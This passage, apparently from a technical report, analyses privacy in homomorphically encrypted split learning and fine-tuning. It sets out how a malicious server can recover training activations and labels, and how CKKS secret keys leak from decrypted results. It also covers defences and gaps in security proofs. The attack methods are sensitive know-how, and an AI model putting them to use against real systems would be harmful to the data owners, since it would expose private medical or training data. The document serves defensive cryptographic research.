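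The server doesn't have to wait an epoch to read the next four. It has kept the ciphertexts from earlier batches, and the client still uses the same secret key. With feature packing, it can send back four of these in place of the outputs for classes 1 to 4, with an encryption of zero for class 5. The client's reply discloses those four features for all four old heartbeats. (The signs still give the labels of the current batch, which the server needs in order to restore the probabilities.)

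After 64 such replies, the server has all 256 activations of each of the four heartbeats. A single channel of 32 numbers takes eight replies, and some channels closely resemble the original signal. Reading one channel of every heartbeat in the training set would take about 26,500 replies, and the last nine epochs provide nearly 30,000.

If the server did this on every batch, training would fail and the client would notice. The client would be less likely to notice eight bad batches among 3,312, especially early in training, when the loss is high anyway. If the activations are so large that the softmax rounds some probabilities to zero, the server can scale the activations down by a known factor before sending them.

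This attack follows from the published message flow, and it also works against Split Ways, which has no weight refresh to exploit. The attack is outside HESplit's semi-honest threat model. Encryption does not prevent it, because the client decrypts the server's message and sends back an unencrypted function of the result. Disclosing decrypted CKKS values can also put the secret key at risk.

### Hiding which class is which

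The client can easily make the labels less informative by secretly shuffling the order of the classes before training. The server then learns which heartbeats share a class but not which class it is, unless the class sizes reveal it. Jiang and colleagues tested a related defence, a secret table that maps labels to other labels, and found that it somewhat weakened their attack.

A small private layer between the server's output and the softmax would break the sign rule, but the server could still group heartbeats by label. Early in training, the network makes nearly the same prediction for every input, so heartbeats with the same label would have nearly the same row in G.

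### Adding noise

Noise has to be large to hide which entry is negative. Suppose an untrained network gives each of five classes a probability of 0.2, so the gradient row is −0.8 for the true class and 0.2 for the others. If the client adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each entry, a server that picks the lowest entry identifies the true class about 99.9% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, larger than any entry in the row, it is still right about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Less noise would hide the label once the network gives the true class a high probability, but by then the server has already received gradients for many of the heartbeats.

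Miao and colleagues measured how much noise degrades language models. The table shows their results for two models trained on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Perplexity measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, text recovered (ROUGE-L) | Llama-3-8B, perplexity | DeepSeek-LLM-7B, text recovered (ROUGE-L) | DeepSeek-LLM-7B, perplexity |
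|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.00 | 4.44 | 1.00 | 4.38 |
| Removing 70% or 80% of gradient entries | 1.00 | 5.29 | 0.99 | 5.39 |
| Differential-privacy noise, ε = 10,240 | 0.56 | 4.67 | 0.74 | 5.00 |
| Gradient Mirage, ε = 512 | 0.20 | 4.45 | 0.07 | 5.30 |
| Training only the client's last layers | No gradient sent | 4.83 | No gradient sent | 5.44 |

The last row is the baseline, because a client that trains only its own last layers gives the server no gradient to attack. Differential-privacy noise with ε = 128 reduced text recovery to 0.02, but it made training unstable and gave worse results than the baseline. Gradient Mirage, Miao and colleagues' defence, barely reduced performance on Llama-3, but on DeepSeek it removed most of the benefit of training the other layers.

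This defense would also be much weaker on the heartbeat protocols. It computes the gradient from only some of the tokens, multiplies each token's share by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000, and randomly changes the gradient's direction. Leaving a heartbeat out of the loss hides its label only for that epoch, and multiplying by a positive factor does not change any sign in G. Only the change of direction could hide the label of a heartbeat that remains in the loss, and that change would have to be large.

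Noise can work better in other settings. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) tests Marvell, a method that shapes the noise to hide the label, on a two-class task. Without noise, the size or direction of the gradient separated the classes almost perfectly (AUC of about 1). With enough of Marvell's noise, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. However, Politis and Pappas found that adding noise to the gradients or rounding them left most of their attacker's extra recovery intact.

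### Averaging over a batch

The client could send only the average row of G. The server can update its biases from that, but not its weights, because the weight gradient pairs each sample's activations with that sample's own row. In the earlier batch of two, feature 1 had values 2 and 1, the entries in G for class 1 were −0.8 and 0.3, and the correct weight gradient was −1.3. Multiplying the summed activations, 3, by the average entry, −0.25, gives −0.75 instead.

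The client would therefore have to compute AᵀG itself, as in Split Ways, but sending the result in plaintext would reopen the leak through the weight gradient. The client would also need another way to get GWᵀ for its own layers.

Even the average reveals something about the labels. Suppose a batch of four contains two heartbeats of class 1, one of class 2 and one of class 5, and the untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.2. The column sums of G are then 0.8 minus the number of heartbeats in each class:

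(−1.2, −0.2, 0.8, 0.8, −0.2).

The server can work out how many heartbeats in a batch belong to each class, but not the class of each heartbeat. Larger batches hide individual heartbeats better, but a malicious server in HESplit could set the batch size to one.

Averaging does not protect the labels from an attacker who knows the activations. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) shows that such an attacker can recover every label from the averaged weight gradient if the batch size is no larger than the rank of the activations. This is the reverse of solving for A when G is known. The attack by Jiang and colleagues needs less information. Their attacker sorts its own data into clusters, tries each way of assigning labels to the clusters, and keeps the assignment whose first gradient best matches the real one. On a breast cancer dataset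 split between two parties, it labelled 92.9% of samples correctly with a neural network. Both attacks require plaintext features, so encrypting A makes averaging safer here than in those settings.

### Encrypting the output gradient

If the client encrypts G, the server can no longer read the signs, and a malicious server no longer gets a readable reply. With feature packing, this adds only five ciphertexts per batch, one per class, to the 256 that the client sends for the activations.

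The server's work grows much more, because to compute AᵀG it now has to multiply ciphertexts by each other 1,280 times per batch and relinearize the results. The client could instead compute AᵀG itself and send it encrypted, but split learning was meant to spare the client this work.

Either way, the updated weights and biases are ciphertexts and must stay encrypted. Returning them in plaintext after a refresh would bring back the leak in HESplit, and the server could also compute the column sums of G from the change in the biases. Because the weights stay encrypted, the next forward pass takes another 1,280 multiplications of two ciphertexts.

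Khan and colleagues avoid this arithmetic in *Split Happens* with function secret sharing, which divides the server's function into two shares. The attacker sees the gradients only with a large random mask added, so it cannot compare them with gradients from its own imitation of the client. Their proof assumes that the attacker holds only one of the two shares, so the client has to trust the two holders not to collude.

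## What the security proofs establish

The usual argument for encrypted split training is short: the encryption scheme is CPA-secure, so the server learns nothing about the client's data. CPA security is a guarantee about single ciphertexts, so extending it to a whole training run takes four premises:

1. CKKS is CPA-secure with the chosen parameters.
2. The client sends the server only ciphertexts and public keys.
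3. The messages that the client encrypts do not depend on the secret key.
4. The server follows the protocol.

The CPA security of CKKS is the best supported of these premises, and even the researchers who later attacked the scheme accept it. The other premises depend on the protocol. In Split Ways and HESplit, the client sends the output gradient G in plaintext along with the ciphertexts, and a security proof for the encryption scheme does not protect data sent unencrypted.

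### A proof about outsiders

In *A More Secure Split*, Khan and colleagues list a proof of security under a malicious threat model among their contributions. The adversary in this proof can intercept and alter every message on the network, but does not block messages or collude with the client or the server. They argue that it learns only when each message was sent, and cannot change a message without being noticed. It would have to break the public-key encryption or the homomorphic encryption to read a message, and forge a signature to alter one undetected. Timestamps are meant to stop it from resending old messages.

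This is roughly what an ordinary encrypted web connection provides. The server, which is not an adversary here, holds the key to the gradient messages and decrypts them, as the protocol requires. The result would therefore still hold if the server used those gradients to reconstruct every heartbeat.

The printed protocol also has two small weaknesses against outsiders. In the first message, the client signs a hash of the evaluation key and the encrypted activations but leaves out the timestamp, although the proof assumes that every signed hash includes it. An outsider could therefore resend an old message with a new timestamp, and the signature would still be valid. In the gradient message, the signature covers a hash of the unencrypted gradients, so an outsider who guessed them exactly could confirm the guess. This is not a practical threat because there are more than a thousand numbers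 to guess. Including the timestamp in the first signature and signing the encrypted gradients instead of the unencrypted ones would fix both problems.

### CURE's proof

Kanpak and colleagues prove a theorem about the server. It compares CURE with the ideal functionality, an imaginary version of training run by a trusted party. The trusted party collects the data, the labels and a description of the model, and does all the training. It sends the outputs of the server's layers to the client and nothing to the server.

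CURE is secure in this sense if a program called a simulator can fake everything the server sees, using only what the server already knows. No efficient test must be able to distinguish the fake from the real thing. The server could then learn anything it could work out from real training from the fake instead, which contains none of the client's secrets.

In CURE, the server sees encrypted weights, encrypted gradients, and the samples, which may or may not be encrypted. The simulator simply encrypts junk in place of the secret values. To show that the server cannot notice, Kanpak and colleagues use a hybrid argument, which replaces the real ciphertexts with junk one at a time. With three ciphertexts, the steps are:

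- real, real, real
- real, real, junk
- real, junk, junk
- junk, junk, junk

Suppose a test could distinguish the first line from the last with an advantage of 0.3. The advantages between neighboring lines must add up to at least 0.3, so for at least one pair the advantage is 0.1 or more. Those two lines differ in a single ciphertext, so the test would break CPA security. For T ciphertexts,

advantage over the whole training run ≤ T × largest advantage on one ciphertext.

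A long training run makes T large, but a negligible advantage multiplied by the number of ciphertexts is still negligible.

Kanpak and colleagues call their proof a sketch, and its simulator needs a repair. The simulator encrypts junk values in place of both the gradients and the weights. But the server computes each new set of weights from the old weights and the latest gradient, so it could repeat the calculation and detect that the simulated weights don't match. The simulator should instead encrypt junk only for the client's messages and compute the weights by running the server's own update on them. This repair leaves the theorem unchanged.

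The noise in CKKS is harder to deal with. The proof has to turn a successful test into an attack on CPA security, and this attack must submit the real message and a junk message to the CPA game without using the secret key. The real message is a gradient that the client computed from decrypted outputs. With an exact encryption scheme, the attack could compute this gradient by running the same training in plaintext. In CKKS, the decrypted outputs contain noise that depends on the secret key, so the gradient also depends very slightly on the key, and CPA security does not cover key-dependent messages.

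This is a gap in the proof rather than an attack. The client encrypts the gradient before sending it, and the security of the evaluation keys already depends on the assumption that CKKS can safely encrypt information about its own key. A proof for CURE could state a similar assumption for the gradients.

The theorem also assumes a semi-honest server. It treats the client as honest, so it does not guarantee that the server's model stays hidden from the client. If the server holds the samples in plaintext, the guarantee covers only what the client adds, mainly the labels.

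### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that CPA security is not enough if an attacker sees decrypted CKKS results. The paper's attack also works on the earlier toy encryption, with secret key 7, modulus 10007 and scale 100.

There, the client encrypted 3 as (1234, 8940). Decrypting this gives 302, or 3.02 after dividing by the scale of 100. Suppose the client publishes 3.02. An attacker who has the ciphertext multiplies by 100 to get 302 and computes 8940 − 302 = 8638. This is the key times 1234, so dividing by 1234 gives the key, 7.

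The published result contains the same noise that was supposed to stop anyone from solving for the key, so the attacker can subtract it. If the client had published 3 instead, the attacker would have been left with 8640. Dividing that by 1234 modulo 10007 gives the wrong key, 9495.

The attacker does not need to know the original message or how the server computed the result. For a ciphertext (u, v) with scale Δ and modulus q,

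s = (v − Δ × decrypted result) / u (mod q).

In real CKKS, u, v and s are polynomials, and the attacker must first convert the decrypted slots back into exact integer coefficients. Each coefficient depends on every slot, so the attacker needs all the slots, at high enough precision to round correctly. If the modulus is a product of distinct primes, as in the heartbeat protocols, one ciphertext is then enough.

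Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four open-source libraries, including SEAL, which TenSEAL uses. They chose a ring size of 65,536 and a modulus of about 350 bits, for an estimated security level well above 256 bits. They encrypted 32,768 numbers at a time and computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials, with 100 runs for each setting. Each run took at most about a minute, mostly to generate keys and compute on ciphertexts. In most settings the attack recovered the key every time, and the failures occurred with very large plaintexts. A second attack, based on lattice reduction, still applies to those cases in theory, but they did not implement it because the dimension is too large for current software. They later ported the first attack to Lattigo, the library that CURE uses.

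They also proposed a stronger definition of security, called IND-CPA-D. As in the CPA game, the attacker submits pairs of messages, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second of every pair. The attacker can also request computations on the ciphertexts and ask for a result to be decrypted, provided that both versions of the messages should give the same answer. (Otherwise the answer would immediately show which version the challenger had encrypted.)

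The IND-CPA-D game gives the attacker decryptions only of honestly computed ciphertexts, so it describes an attacker who watches without interfering, like a semi-honest server. With an exact scheme, these decryptions don't help the attacker, who could compute the results itself, so IND-CPA-D is equivalent to CPA security. With CKKS, however, the decryptions include noise that the attacker could not have predicted.

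### What Split Ways and HESplit disclose

The weight refresh in HESplit is a disclosure of this kind, because the client returns the decrypted, masked weights in plaintext. The mask does not prevent the attack, which works for any message. If the client returned every slot, a semi-honest server could compute the secret key and decrypt all the activations it had stored.

Ordinary 32-bit numbers would be precise enough for this at HESplit's scale of 2²¹. CKKS slots can hold complex numbers. If the client returned only the real parts, the server would get half as many equations from each ciphertext and would need two ciphertexts instead of one.

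However, the heartbeat layer has only 1,280 weights, and a ciphertext has 4,096 slots when N = 8,192. If the client returns only the slots that hold weights, the server cannot recover the exact coefficients, and the attack does not work as published. The risk therefore depends on the packing and on how much of each decrypted vector the client returns. Li and Micciancio did not test split learning, so this risk is inferred from the conditions of their attack and has not been demonstrated.

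Split Ways discloses less. The client never returns the outputs Z, but the server can work out the differences between them from G. If it subtracts the class 5 ciphertext from the class 1 ciphertext, it gets a ciphertext whose decryption it partly knows. With feature packing and a batch of four, it knows four of the 4,096 slots. Over ten epochs, it gets such partial results from about 33,000 batches, all under the same key. The published attack does not cover partial results, but CPA security gives no guarantee about them either.

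A malicious server could recover the secret key more directly. In the toy example, it could send (100, 0) instead of a genuine result. The client would compute 0 − 7 × 100 = −700 and divide by 100 to get −7, the negative of the secret key. In HESplit, the client would return this number during the refresh. In Split Ways, the server could infer the number from G by comparing it with a known output for another class.

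The CKKS version would reveal the key a few slots at a time, and a server with Galois keys could rotate the remaining slots into the positions it can see. This follows from the scheme's algebra and the published message flow. It is also an example of a known weakness, since no homomorphic scheme is secure against attackers who can repeatedly choose ciphertexts and see them decrypted.

### When the client encrypts its reply

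CURE's client also decrypts a result and computes something from it, but encrypts the reply. The server therefore never sees the decrypted values that Li and Micciancio's attack requires.

Akavia and Vald (2021), in *On the Privacy of Protocols based on CPA-Secure Homomorphic Encryption*, showed that CPA security can still be insufficient in this situation, even with exact schemes. Akavia, Gentry and colleagues, in *Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption*, give the details. They take any CPA-secure scheme and build a trapdoor into it:

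1. Key generation picks a random message m* and adds an encryption of it to the public key. It also adds a value that lets anyone recognize m* but not compute it.
2. The new scheme encrypts messages in pairs. If the second message is m*, it outputs both messages unencrypted. Otherwise it encrypts them normally.

The new scheme is still CPA-secure, because an attacker has no practical way to find m* and submit it. But a malicious server can use m* without finding it, because the public key contains an encryption of it. The server pairs that encryption with the client's encrypted input x and asks the client to refresh the pair. The client decrypts the pair to (x, m*) and encrypts it again, which triggers the trapdoor, so a single request makes the client send x in plaintext.

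This means that CPA security is not enough to prove a protocol of this type safe against a malicious server. It is not an attack on CURE, because CKKS has no such trapdoor.

Akavia and colleagues define funcCPA, a stronger property than CPA security. The attacker plays the CPA game but can also submit any ciphertext with a function from an agreed set and receive an encryption of the function's value on the underlying plaintext. If a scheme is secure in this game, protocols in which the client answers such requests are private even against malicious servers.

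The proofs show how to achieve funcCPA with schemes that allow sanitization, a step that re-randomizes a ciphertext so that it reveals nothing about the computation that produced it. They also establish a version of funcCPA for three exact schemes, BV, BGV and B/FV, when each level has its own keys. They do not establish it for CKKS.

How the client handles invalid ciphertexts can also affect privacy. In *How to Handle Invalid Queries for Malicious-Private Protocols Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, Nuida (2022) found that Akavia and Vald's conditions do not always ensure privacy if the client rejects an invalid request, and proposed returning a random ciphertext instead. Akavia and colleagues reply that their guarantee holds however errors are handled, as long as the security game and the real client handle them identically.

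CPA security is provably enough against a semi-honest server if the client's input alone determines every message the client encrypts. CURE nearly meets this condition. Its gradients also depend on the server's starting weights, but the server chose those, so a proof can account for them. The remaining gap is the CKKS noise, as in CURE's own proof.

This table shows how the conditions apply to the three protocols:

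| | Split Ways | HESplit | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption scheme | CKKS | CKKS | CKKS |
| What the client sends after decrypting | G and AᵀG, in plaintext | G and masked weights, in plaintext | Gradient, encrypted |
| Decrypted slots the server can see | A few, indirectly through G | Masked weights directly, and a few slots through G | None |
| Is CPA security enough against a semi-honest server? | No | No | Yes, except for the gap about noise |
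| Is CPA security enough against a malicious server? | No | No | No |

### Noise flooding and rounding

A client that has to disclose a decrypted result can first add random noise to hide the encryption noise, a technique called noise flooding. In the toy example, the client could add a random number between −50 and 50 to 302. If it adds 37, it publishes 3.39, and the attacker's calculation gives the wrong key.

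More added noise gives better protection but a less accurate result. If the added noise is uniform over a range 2ᵏ times as wide as the encryption noise, an attacker gains an advantage of at most about 2⁻ᵏ from one disclosed number, and the number loses roughly k bits of precision.

Noise flooding would be a serious problem for HESplit. With the smaller parameter set, the encryption noise is around 0.001 per weight, by the earlier estimate. Flooding noise a thousand times larger would be about 1, as large as many of the weights, but still too small for a proof by this simple method. The client discloses 1,280 weights in each of about 33,000 batches, or roughly 2²⁵ numbers in total, and the advantages add up across them. So k would have to be well above 25, which would require a much larger scale and modulus.

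Li and Micciancio also warn against adding fresh noise each time the client decrypts the same ciphertext, because an attacker could average the noise away. Computing the noise from the ciphertext and a secret key avoids this, since the same ciphertext always gets the same noise. Flooding requires an impractically large modulus to protect an unlimited number of decryptions, so they suggest limiting the number in advance.

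Later work tries to reduce the overhead. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues use differential privacy to strengthen CPA-secure approximate schemes. In *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Bossuat, Costache and colleagues aim for practical security with at most q decryptions. In *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, Ogilvie (2025) seeks the same kind of protection with less noise.

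The client could also round its results. If the encryption noise is at most 0.001 and the client rounds to the nearest 0.1, the noise can change the rounded result only when the true value is within 0.001 of a rounding boundary, which happens about 2% of the time. A larger scale would make this rarer. If CURE's client rounded the outputs before computing the gradient, the gradient would usually not depend on the secret key, which would nearly close the gap in the proof.

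These measures protect the key, not the information that the client intends to send, such as G and AᵀG in Split Ways.

Li and Micciancio told the library developers about the attack in October 2020. Some developers warned users to decrypt only in tightly controlled settings where the results stay private, and others added countermeasures. The attack no longer worked on the development versions of HElib and PALISADE that Li and Micciancio tested afterwards. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from PALISADE's successor, OpenFHE, also cautions that CPA security may be too weak for some applications of approximate schemes. In split training, the simplest way to follow this advice is to encrypt every reply that depends on a decrypted result, as CURE does.

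### Checking the server's work

None of these security definitions guarantees that the server computes correctly. A server could skip updates, use old weights or return an encryption of random numbers, and the client might notice only that training was going badly. Kanpak and colleagues say protecting CURE against a malicious server would require verifiable computation, in which the server proves that it did the agreed calculation. They leave this to future work.

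In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025) add such proofs to split learning that does not use homomorphic encryption. A zk-SNARK is a short proof that a computation is correct, which anyone can check quickly without seeing the computation's private inputs. In their design, both sides attach proofs to the values they exchange. A trusted party generates the proofs and another checks them, although the researchers say the participants could generate their own if they had enough computing power.

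The calculation that they describe proving is much narrower than a training step. It is

W′ = W + K·U,

where W and W′ are the old and new values, K is a weighting factor and U is the private update. With one participant, K is a single number. Suppose W is 5, K is 0.5 and a dishonest server wants W′ to be 9. It can choose U = 8, and the equation holds. Any new value has a matching U, so this equation does not show that the update came from the agreed data or from a correct gradient. To show that, the proof would have to cover the forward pass, the loss and the backward pass as well.

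Speed is already a problem for this simple equation. Alaa and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, using circuits of 500, 700 and 1,000 variables. Training was always slower with proofs, and the time per batch rose with the size of the circuit and the number of clients. The heartbeat layer's 1,280 weights would not fit in their largest circuit.

Encryption would add far more work. With feature packing and N = 8,192, the 5,120 multiplications in a plaintext forward pass for four heartbeats become about 21 million coefficient multiplications. CURE's encrypted weights would require even more. Kanpak and colleagues are still optimistic, citing recent zero-knowledge proofs of training that can verify gradient updates without revealing the model or the data.

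Checking a complete proof before decrypting anything would also give the client some confidentiality. The server could no longer substitute a ciphertext designed to reveal the secret key or old activations, because that ciphertext would not be the result of the agreed calculation. But the proof would not stop the leaks from G and AᵀG in Split Ways, because the client sends those to an honest server too.

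## Protocols that leave the server only ciphertexts

In Split Ways and HESplit, the server can read its updated weights after every batch, so it can compute AᵀG from the change in them. A protocol can avoid this by having the server update weights it cannot read, or by never changing the server's weights. CURE takes the first approach, and some recent protocols for fine-tuning language models take the second.

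### CURE's training loop

Kanpak and colleagues reverse the usual split, so the server runs the first layers of the network, and the client runs the last layers and keeps the labels. They call this inverted split learning and intend it for a client that wants to outsource data storage as well as part of the training.

At setup, the client generates the keys and sends the server the public ones. Each side picks random starting weights, and the server encrypts its own under the client's public key. If the data are private, the client also encrypts the samples and uploads them. Each batch then goes as follows:

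1. The server runs its layers with the encrypted weights and sends the client the encrypted output.
2. The client decrypts the output, runs its own layers in plaintext and computes the loss from the labels.
3. The client updates its own weights. It also computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output it received, encrypts this gradient and sends it to the server.
4. The server multiplies the encrypted gradient by the inputs to its layers, which gives encrypted weight gradients, and uses them to update its encrypted weights.

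The small network from earlier shows the difference from HESplit. Suppose the server has one layer and the client computes only the softmax and the loss. The sample is (2, 1), the outputs are (3, 3), and the output gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). The server receives this gradient as a ciphertext, multiplies it by 2 and by 1, and subtracts a tenth of the results from its weights. The new weights are still (1.1, 0.05) for class 1 and (−0.1, 1.95) for class 2, but the server holds them only as ciphertexts. It knows the old weights because it chose them, but it cannot get a readable gradient by subtracting the encrypted new weights from them.

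The samples never change, so the client has to encrypt them only once. In HESplit, the client encrypts a new activation map for every batch because its own layers keep changing. The drawback is that the server stores the client's raw samples in encrypted form. If someone broke the encryption years later, they would get the samples without having to reconstruct them from activations.

CURE's security theorem assumes that all of the server's parameters are ciphertexts. The description of the implementation is less clear, since it mentions "plaintext-encoded" biases and convolution kernels placed in plaintext masks. Plaintext would be harmless for the starting values, which the server already knows. But if the server could still read its biases after an update, the change would again reveal how many samples of each class a batch contains. Anyone who uses the code should check that these parameters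 become ciphertexts after the first update.

### Protecting only the labels

CURE has a mode that needs less computation because the server can read the samples. In the first layer, the server multiplies encrypted weights by unencrypted samples rather than by other ciphertexts. In deeper layers, it still has to multiply ciphertexts by each other because the inputs are encrypted.

Kanpak and colleagues use the example of genetic data on autism. They argue that the genomes may be stored unencrypted because, unlike the labels, they generally do not show whether a person is affected.

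This mode hides only what the labels add to the samples. Kanpak and colleagues write that the server cannot deduce the labels from the encrypted gradients "better than random guessing", but it may be able to predict them from the samples. Heartbeats are a bad case, because a server that can read them could train an accurate classifier on public recordings and label many of the client's heartbeats without looking at any of its messages. For a trait that genes predict poorly, the protection is worth more. (A genome can also identify the person it came from, whatever happens to the label.)

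When the samples are encrypted, the server can read only the public keys, the settings, and the sizes and timing of the messages. The security proof still has a gap concerning CKKS noise.

### Choosing where to cut

The server gets only ciphertexts wherever the cut is, so with encrypted samples the client can choose the cut for speed. Kanpak and colleagues provide an estimator for this. Its inputs include the speed of a rotation on the server's hardware, the bandwidth, the memory limits and the training time that the user wants. It finds the deepest cut the server can handle and the shallowest one the client can handle. For each cut in between, it adds up

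server time + client time + communication time

and recommends the cut with the lowest total that satisfies the limits. If none does, it reports which limit is the problem.

For a linear layer, the estimator takes the server's work to be proportional to

(inputs × outputs) / (N/2) × log₂(outputs),

with layer sizes rounded up to powers of two. It doubles this to include the backward pass, multiplies by the number of samples and adds the cost of any bootstrapping. One of the test networks classifies handwritten digits with layers of 784, 128, 32 and 10 neurons. With N = 8,192, the first linear layer counts as 1,024 × 128 / 4,096 × 7 = 224 rotations, and the second as only 128 × 32 / 4,096 × 5 = 5. A server that already runs the first layer can therefore take on the second for very little extra, apart from the polynomial activation between them. The client then receives 32 numbers per image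 instead of 128 and has 320 weights left to train instead of 4,416.

The communication formula seems to underestimate how much data is sent. It is correct only if the outputs fill every slot of the ciphertexts, but the linear layer puts each sample's outputs in a separate ciphertext. For 128 outputs and 4,096 slots, the formula would be 32 times too low unless the server merged the outputs of different samples. It also includes only what the server sends.

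Kanpak and colleagues report that the predicted running times were within 4.7% of the measured ones. However, they had no measurements for some of the cuts and extrapolated the errors for those cuts from the others.

### Training a final layer under encryption

CURE's client has to be online for every batch. In *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the client uploads its data and the server does nearly all of the training alone.

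HETAL uses transfer learning. Both sides have a public pretrained network, such as an image model that turns a picture into 768 numbers called features. The client runs this network on its data, encrypts the features and the labels, and sends them to the server, which trains a new final layer on them. In this report's notation, the features are A, and the server computes Z, the softmax, G and AᵀG under encryption. The pretrained network stays fixed, so the client doesn't need GWᵀ and the server sends no backward message.

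To show why the features need encryption, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered 50% to 70% of the input words from the features of a language model.

The hard part is the softmax, which the client computes in the other protocols. A polynomial can approximate it only over a limited range, and its inputs grow during training. On handwritten digits, the largest input grew from 0.38 to over 100. HETAL first subtracts the largest input from all of them, which doesn't change the softmax. With a limit of 8, for example, the inputs (8, 10, 13) become (−5, −3, 0), which are within range. Reducing each input to the limit separately would turn all three into 8, and the softmax would give each class a probability of a third instead of (0.006, 0.047, 0.946). HETAL also uses polynomials that squeeze large inputs into a small range, and the combined method works for inputs from −128 to 128.

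The only information the server can read during training is the client's signal to stop. After each epoch, the server sends the client the encrypted outputs for a separate validation set. The client decrypts them, computes the loss, and tells the server to stop once the loss has not improved for three epochs. Lee and colleagues say this signal does not seem useful for recovering data. If training can last up to 32 epochs, the stopping time has 32 possible values and can reveal at most 5 bits. This limit holds even if a malicious server sends other ciphertexts in place of the validation outputs. The client could remove the signal by fixing the number of epochs in advance.

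Training took between 9 and 57 minutes on five datasets, and accuracy was at most 0.51 percentage points lower than without encryption. Lee and colleagues chose the parameters with a security estimator for sparse secrets, which the 2024 guidelines do not cover.

The client's reason for using this service is less clear. The client has already run a large pretrained network on every sample, and training a final layer with a few thousand weights takes much less computation. Lee and colleagues answer that the client may lack the expertise to train a model. Such a client would probably also process its unencrypted data with software that the server provides, so they suggest publishing the source code for others to check.

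### Encrypted adapters on the server

A final layer can only recombine features that the pretrained network already computes. Later work also adapts the network's inner layers. *I can't see it but I can Fine-tune it* (2024) builds on earlier methods for encrypted matrix multiplication and softmax to fine-tune transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say in *FELID* (2026) that the earlier attempts mostly tuned only the transformer's classification layer.

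*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024), by Rho and colleagues, goes further by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, D and U, so the layer computes

Z = AW + ADU + b.

The thin matrices D and U are together called an adapter. If W is 2,048 × 2,048 and the adapter has a rank of 8, W has about 4.2 million weights and the adapter has 32,768, less than 1% as many. The server can read W but holds the adapter only as ciphertexts under the client's key. Rho and colleagues also replace the transformer's softmax with a function that is easier to approximate.

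FELID keeps this arrangement and speeds up the encrypted arithmetic. The client encrypts its input, and the server runs the forward pass, the loss and the adapter updates. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a two-layer model with a batch size of 16 takes 650 seconds, eight times faster than with Rho and colleagues' system.

These designs have the simplest security argument because the client sends nothing that depends on a decrypted result. CPA security is therefore enough to protect the data during training, without the gap in CURE's proof. Zhang and colleagues assume a semi-honest server. A malicious server would also learn nothing from the ciphertexts, but it could return a badly trained model.

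### Frozen weights on the server and adapters on the client

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) puts the adapter on the client instead. The base model is public and its weights never change. For each linear layer, the client encrypts A and the server returns an encryption of AW. The client decrypts this, adds ADU + b, applies any non-linear function and encrypts the result for the next layer. In the backward pass, the client encrypts G and the server returns an encryption of GWᵀ.

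The client can compute everything else itself. The gradients for the adapter are

- for U: (AD)ᵀG
- for D: AᵀGUᵀ

and the client has all of these matrices in plaintext.

In the small network, let D be a column of two ones and let U start at (0, 0). For the sample (2, 1), AD is 3, and the outputs are (3, 3) as before, so G is again (−0.5, 0.5). The gradient for U is 3 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (−1.5, 1.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, U becomes (0.15, −0.15), and the outputs for this sample become (3.45, 2.55). The network has learned from the sample without any change to W.

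For the server, then,

(W before − W after) / η = 0

in every batch, whatever the data are. It never needs AᵀG, so the client doesn't have to send it or help to refresh any weights. The server also doesn't need to read G, because it only multiplies G by fixed numbers. Freezing the weights would not be enough without the encryption, since a readable G would still show the labels and a readable A would still show the data.

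Fixed weights also make the server's work easier. It never multiplies two ciphertexts together, and each ciphertext goes through only one linear layer before the client decrypts it, so there is no bootstrapping. However, the client has to decrypt and reply at four points in each transformer layer: once for the three attention inputs together, once for the attention output, and twice in the feed-forward part. For the 16-layer model in the experiments, that makes about 128 round trips per training step.

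Frery and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server and say that it learns nothing about the data or the adapter, apart from what side channels such as timing might reveal. They do not test any attacks. Their encrypted training run lasted only five steps, and its loss closely matched that of an unencrypted run with the same rounding. Their results for longer training come from unencrypted runs.

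The encryption scheme works with whole numbers, so the client divides each token's activations by a scale and rounds them. For activations of (2, −1, 0.5), the scale is 2/127 and the rounded values are (127, −64, 32). According to the paper, the client sends these scales to the server. If it sends them in plaintext, the server learns the largest activation of every token at every layer, which could undermine the guarantee.

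The scales could be enough for the server to read the text. In Llama models, which Frery and colleagues use, the input to the first linear layer depends only on the token itself. The server has the public model, so it could compute the scale for every token in the vocabulary and look up the ones it receives. At full precision, most scales would match only one token or a few. This follows from the model's design, but nobody has reported testing it. The server doesn't use the scales, because the client multiplies by them after decryption, so the client can simply not send them.

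In *HE-OFT* (2026), several clients each train an adapter and a final layer on a frozen public model. Each client keeps its adapter local and uploads the encrypted change in its final layer once. The server combines these changes without decrypting them. Each party holds only a piece of the secret key, so the server and one client could not decrypt another client's upload by themselves. The clients do not share their adapters because, with an encrypted adapter inside the network, they would have to compute every later layer under encryption.

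### Splitting values between two servers

A client can do without homomorphic encryption if it can find two servers that will not collude against it. *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) randomly splits each activation into two numbers that add up to it, then gives one to a server called the orchestrator and the other to a helper.

For example, the client can split (2, 1) into (50, −30) and (−48, 31). With the small network's weights, the servers compute (50, −60) and (−48, 62). These add up to (2, 2), and adding the bias once gives the correct outputs, (3, 3). Each server sees only random-looking numbers. The method fails for non-linear functions. ReLU turns the shares 50 and −48 into 50 and 0, which add up to 50 instead of 2. Batbaatar and Yoon would therefore need a further protocol to get exact results if the servers' layers were non-linear.

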